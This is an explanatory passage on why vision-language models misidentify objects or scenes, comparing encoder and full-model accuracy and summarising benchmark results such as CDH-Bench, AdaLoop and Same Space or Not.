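When vision-language models name objects, much of the accuracy loss seems to occur after the image encoder. LLaVA-OneVision uses a SigLIP encoder, and Kisel and colleagues tested both on the same relabelled photographs. SigLIP scored 86.5% by itself, while LLaVA-OneVision scored 70.6% under its best protocol. The two versions of the encoder may differ, and matching a picture to a name from a list is easier than writing the name. But the 16-point gap suggests that the encoder's output contained more information than the language model used.

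A language model can also rely on what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on images that agree with common sense and images that contradict it. The contradictory images are probably edited or generated, since such scenes are hard to photograph. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on the expected scenes and 63.7% on the unexpected ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't show this weakness on yes-or-no questions, scoring 87.7% and 90.3%, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 7.3 points lower on the unexpected scenes.

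The encoder can limit accuracy when a task needs close inspection. Most encoders process a picture once, in the same way whatever the question. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder's original weights but adds small modules that adjust its layers to the question, and runs a group of layers up to three times. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ordinary fine-tuning of the language model and the connecting network gave 49.9% accuracy. Adjusting the encoder to the question raised this to 60.0%, and repeating the layers then raised it to 64.6%. The training examples were the same each time, so the gains came from how the encoder processed the picture.

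Han and colleagues used computer-generated puzzles, on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1%, GPT-6 Astra 82.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 62.8% and Qwen3.5 31.7%.

The cause of the viewpoint errors is less clear. On 100 questions from *Same Space or Not*, accuracy rose from 24% to 61% when Cao and colleagues gave the exact position of each camera. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out where each picture was taken from. Training on correct answers also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on new rooms from 21.9% to 33.3%, and adding explanations to the training examples raised it to 41.8%.
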